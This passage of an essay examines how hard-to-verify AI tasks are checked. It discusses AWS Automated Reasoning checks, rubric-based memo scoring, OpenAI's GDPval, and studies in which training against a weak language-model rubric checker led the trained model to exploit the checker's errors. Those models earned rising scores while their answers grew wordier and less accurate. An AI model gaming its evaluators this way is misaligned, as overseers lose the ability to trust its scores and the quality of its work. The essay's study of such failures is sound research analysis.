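The law is a useful rule of thumb, but it depends heavily on the qualifier "possible to solve". Factoring a 600-digit product of two large primes has the first four properties, but every wrong guess scores zero, however sensible it was, so a model that never succeeds gets no information about what to change. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a smoother score, but that doesn't help if every result is a failure. Starting with small numbers would give the model something to learn from, but nobody knows a method that still works at 600 digits.

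Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. The record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, so it can't show how much worse AI does on them.

He says that some tasks are hard to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether people should eat only bison and broccoli would take years. But he argues that preparation can make some tasks easier to check, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes test cases. Developers have tried to do the same for office work.

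The fourth property obscures a problem for these tasks. Random mistakes in a check largely cancel out over thousands of attempts, but if the check always makes the same mistake, training teaches the model to exploit that mistake, as happened with the mathematics judge that Kenton and colleagues used.

### Turning a written policy into logic

Many office questions are about what a company's rules allow. Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works.

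1. A language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules. For example, a variable might record whether it is the low season, and a rule might set the low-season fee at 75 percent of the regular one.
2. People can then review the rules in structured English and try them on test questions.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables.
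4. A solver, which is a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold together, compares the three translations. By default, the service reports an ambiguous translation unless all three agree.
5. If they agree, the solver reports whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or depends on something nobody has stated.

One example is a park with an admission fee of $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, sold in fives, but using credits limits the discount to 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no.

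Without credits she would pay $22.50 plus $10 plus tax, or $35.75, which is too much. With credits the fee is $38.13, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. She then spends $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, and gets in with six cents to spare. The solver found this case, but two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly approved the chatbot's answer.

However, the six cents depend on how "final expense" is translated. If the park charges tax on the whole fee of $38.13 instead of on what the visitor spends, she needs $35.94, and the chatbot was right. The solver would prove that answer too if the translation used that meaning.

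#### What the 99 percent measures

AWS announced Automated Reasoning checks in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) described that figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* later limited the claim to unambiguous translations.

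An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 377 correct and 186 incorrect answers about policy documents, using rules that nobody had vetted. They report 99.4 percent "soundness", meaning that 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. They acknowledge that a checker that never approved anything would score 100 percent on this measure. The table shows the results in a form closer to completeness and soundness in an interactive proof.

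| Checker | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Approvals that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Three language models that must all agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 86.3% | 21.1% | 10.8% |

The service rejected or set aside about six correct answers in seven. That can be sensible when a wrong approval promises a customer money, because staff can handle the answers it doesn't approve. But the researchers made most of the incorrect answers by mechanically altering correct ones, and An and colleagues say these may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

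A chatbot can also use the solver's objections to revise its answer. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent in a test on the policies of six businesses, using rules that people had vetted. Repeated revision gives a bad answer many chances to pass, so a lax checker is dangerous here. The test set included 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents. After up to ten revisions, a single Claude model acting as judge approved answers to all 14, the panel of three approved answers to nine, and the solver approved an answer to one.

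#### Vague rules and words like "reasonable"

Human judgment made the biggest difference when An and colleagues vetted Ryanair's refund policy. The policy said that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it didn't make clear whether this included passengers who flew anyway, or what happens if someone dies on the day of travel, so someone had to decide how to interpret it. After several hours of such work, the system approved 45.5 percent of correct answers instead of 25 percent, and none of the 18 incorrect ones. With only 18 incorrect answers, though, the true rate of mistaken approvals could still be as high as about 15 percent.

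A word like "reasonable" is harder to translate, because the company may have chosen it to leave room for judgment. Suppose a travel policy reimburses reasonable hotel costs. The translation could set a limit of $200 a night, which is easy to check, but the company would then refuse a $230 room in a city where every other hotel costs $300. The translation could instead make "the cost is reasonable" a yes-or-no variable. The solver can then prove that the company pays if the cost is reasonable, but someone still has to judge whether it is. If the chatbot writes that a $600 room is reasonable and the company will therefore pay, the translation may treat the first claim as a given fact, and the answer will pass.

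AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a check can miss details its policy doesn't cover. For example, a student's claim that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

AWS offers several remedies for unclear wording. Its *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* attributes most ambiguous translations to vague descriptions of variables. If a variable counts months of service and its description doesn't mention months, "two years" may become 2 instead of 24. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that rewrites such descriptions automatically. When a customer's question is unclear, *Address failed automated reasoning tests* recommends asking the customer what she meant. These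 remedies can't establish what the company meant by "reasonable". An AWS blog post for financial firms states that the method doesn't suit subjective decisions that need human judgment.

Researchers working on similar translations have run into the same trouble. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) converts written requirements into a logic for sequences of events. Before testing it, the researchers removed 48 percent of the existing benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. With driving laws, the main obstacle was a shortage of basic statements from which to build the formulas. Jackson's advice to engineers about choosing basic terms and writing down how to recognize them applies here too.

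### Scoring a memo with a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. A checker marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. Teachers have long graded essays this way. A language model can apply a rubric in seconds, so developers can use the model to score thousands of answers.

Suppose a bakery company with $2 million in cash wants advice on opening ten shops in a neighboring city. Its files show that its three existing shops outside its home city each lose $80,000 a year. Each new shop needs a ten-year lease at $60,000 a year.

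Memo A is 14 pages long and recommends opening all ten shops. It lists the losses as one of five risks and proposes monitoring them. Memo B is one page long and advises against the plan. It points out that the leases commit the company to $6 million, and that if the new shops do as badly as the old ones, they will lose $800,000 a year and use up the cash in two and a half years.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
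|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates what the plan will cost | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the company's own figures | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Names at least three competitors | 15 | Yes | No |
| Discusses at least three risks | 15 | Yes | No |
| Compares at least two alternatives | 15 | Yes | No |
| Gives a timetable | 10 | Yes | No |
| Makes no unsupported claims | 5 | No | Yes |
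| Score | 100 | 95 | 45 |

Every line of this rubric is sensible, and a checker who made no mistakes would give these scores. Yet unless someone knows a reason to expect better results from the new shops, the owner should follow Memo B. The rubric misformalizes the task because it lists what good memos usually contain, while the owner wanted good advice.

The author could add a 60-point criterion that the memo must not recommend expansion without explaining why the existing shops lose money. Memo B would then win by 105 points to 95. But an author who knows to add this has already worked out most of the answer. A general criterion such as "the advice is sound" would cover every case, but the checker would still have to answer the original question. For the strategic problems that Rittel and Webber called wicked, people may not agree on what a sound answer is.

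### Comparing the work itself

The alternative to a rubric is to show professionals two pieces of work and ask which is better. OpenAI did this on a large scale in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5 percent of US output, OpenAI picked the occupations with the highest total wages that consist mostly of computer work, 44 in all, including lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

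For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by people and by AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. That result is a year old, and newer models have probably improved on it. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because some models have recognizable habits and Grok sometimes named itself.

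OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the experts' choices. It agreed with them 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. If there were no ties, a coin toss would agree with an expert about half the time, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' 21-point margin over chance.

What the 71 percent agreement rate means depends on why experts disagree. If one piece of work in each comparison is truly better and experts make independent mistakes, each expert must be right about 82 percent of the time, and the automated grader about 75 percent. A panel of experts could then get close to the right answer. But if experts disagree because some value a clear layout and others value thorough analysis, there may be no right answer, and Wei's first property fails.

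These figures also come from ordinary work, which nobody had optimized to score well with the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work informal. Its instructions give the full context, and the model answers once without asking questions. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged this and planned broader, more interactive editions. They also found that models did worse with less context. An expert who compares two memos for an hour can see errors and omissions but not how the advice turns out. Similarly, the judges in the Nigerian business plan competition couldn't predict from the plans how the businesses would turn out.

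### Training against a rubric

Human comparison is far too slow for training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained on 12,519 medical questions, going through the full set five times. At one answer per question in each pass and an hour per answer, grading would have taken one expert more than 30 years of full-time work. They used a language model as the checker instead, with rubrics written for each question.

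Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three frontier models took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the checker had just started to credit but all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
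|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Change in overall quality, medicine (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 |
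| Change in overall quality, science (7-point scale) | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. On ordinary answers before training, the checker had wrongly credited only about 10 percent of the medical criteria, but by the end about two-thirds of the credit the model was newly learning to get was wrong. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, an existing test of medical conversations, where the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

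With the strong checker, the rubric score was much closer to the panel's, but the rubric itself was still flawed. The last two rows come from judges who compared answers without a rubric. In all four runs, these judges preferred the untrained model overall. In medicine, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions, while the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

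Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and less than 9 percent rewarded avoiding something. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6 percent of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. It's easy to list the facts a good answer should contain and very hard to list every way it could mislead. Memo A also gets its 95 points for what it includes.

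*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found something similar in medical consultations. Training raised coverage of the required content by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Judges from two model families, which were not shown a rubric, preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of the comparisons and the other in nearly all. The paper attributes this to adding up the criteria, which lets points for coverage offset an inappropriate answer.

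In both studies the independent judges were language models too. Mahmoud and colleagues confirmed that their panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but they didn't check whether it agreed with experts on overall quality. They also ran each setup only once. The finding that rubric scores and overall quality can diverge is fairly secure, since the two studies agree and the effects are large, but doctors might judge the loss in quality to be larger or smaller.

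#### What narrows the gap

A stronger checker helps most in these experiments, cutting the loss of quality by more than half. Stopping training early also helps, if developers can tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely tracked the panel's score, and with the weak checker it peaked midway through training, while the training score was still climbing.

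Others have changed the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, noticed that some parts of the score fell while the total rose. They compare answers with each other on each aspect of quality separately, so that an aspect with many criteria doesn't outweigh one with few, and they use overall preferences between answers to find aspects that the rubric missed. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

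Using overall preferences seems the most promising of these in principle, because it adds information that the rubric lacks. But a person or model has to supply those preferences, and training can then exploit their judgment.

### Language models as checkers

All these methods assume that a language model can check work better than it can produce it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, using puzzles whose solutions are easy to check exactly, such as coloring small networks.

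GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 coloring puzzles on the first try. When it also checked its own answers and tried again after each rejection, it solved only two. In a separate test, it judged 72.4 percent of 500 proposed colorings correctly, but calling every coloring wrong would have scored 76.4 percent. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct colorings, often because it reported lines that weren't there.

GPT-4 was much more useful with an exact checker. It solved 40 puzzles when asked the same question up to 15 times, until a program confirmed an answer. Telling it what was wrong with its last answer did no better. Although self-checking was sometimes harmful, it raised the score from 40 to 55 percent on a planning puzzle about stacking blocks.

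Stechly and colleagues concluded that people who expect models to be good critics are misapplying complexity theory. They argued that the theory compares the steps that the best procedures need, and that a puzzle's difficulty should hardly matter to a model that is mostly recalling text that resembles the question. They are right about the misapplication, because even if there is a quick way to check colorings, a model may not follow it when asked whether a coloring is correct. But their experiment can't show that models mostly retrieve text, since poor checking could have other causes.

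Newer models check much better than GPT-4. On the medical criteria, GPT-5 agreed with the reference panel 92.6 percent of the time, about ten points more than GPT-4o-mini, and on science the difference was 17 points. A model that can run code can also write the coloring check itself. In the GDPval experiments, GPT-5 often produced PDFs with stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn its files into images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent. Experts also preferred its work five percentage points more often.

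Anyone who looks can see these errors. The gains are less consistent on harder material, and in Zhang and colleagues' simulations Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly at checking the hardest questions. With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 55 percent of the correct answers about policy documents, up from 35 percent, but it also approved more of the incorrect ones.

Better checkers also seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as weaker ones, only less often. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36 percent of them, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35 percent, the checker credited something the answer never stated, and in 29 percent it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A memo that names a risk without explaining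 it, or confidently discusses a related topic, could therefore still earn points from a strong checker.
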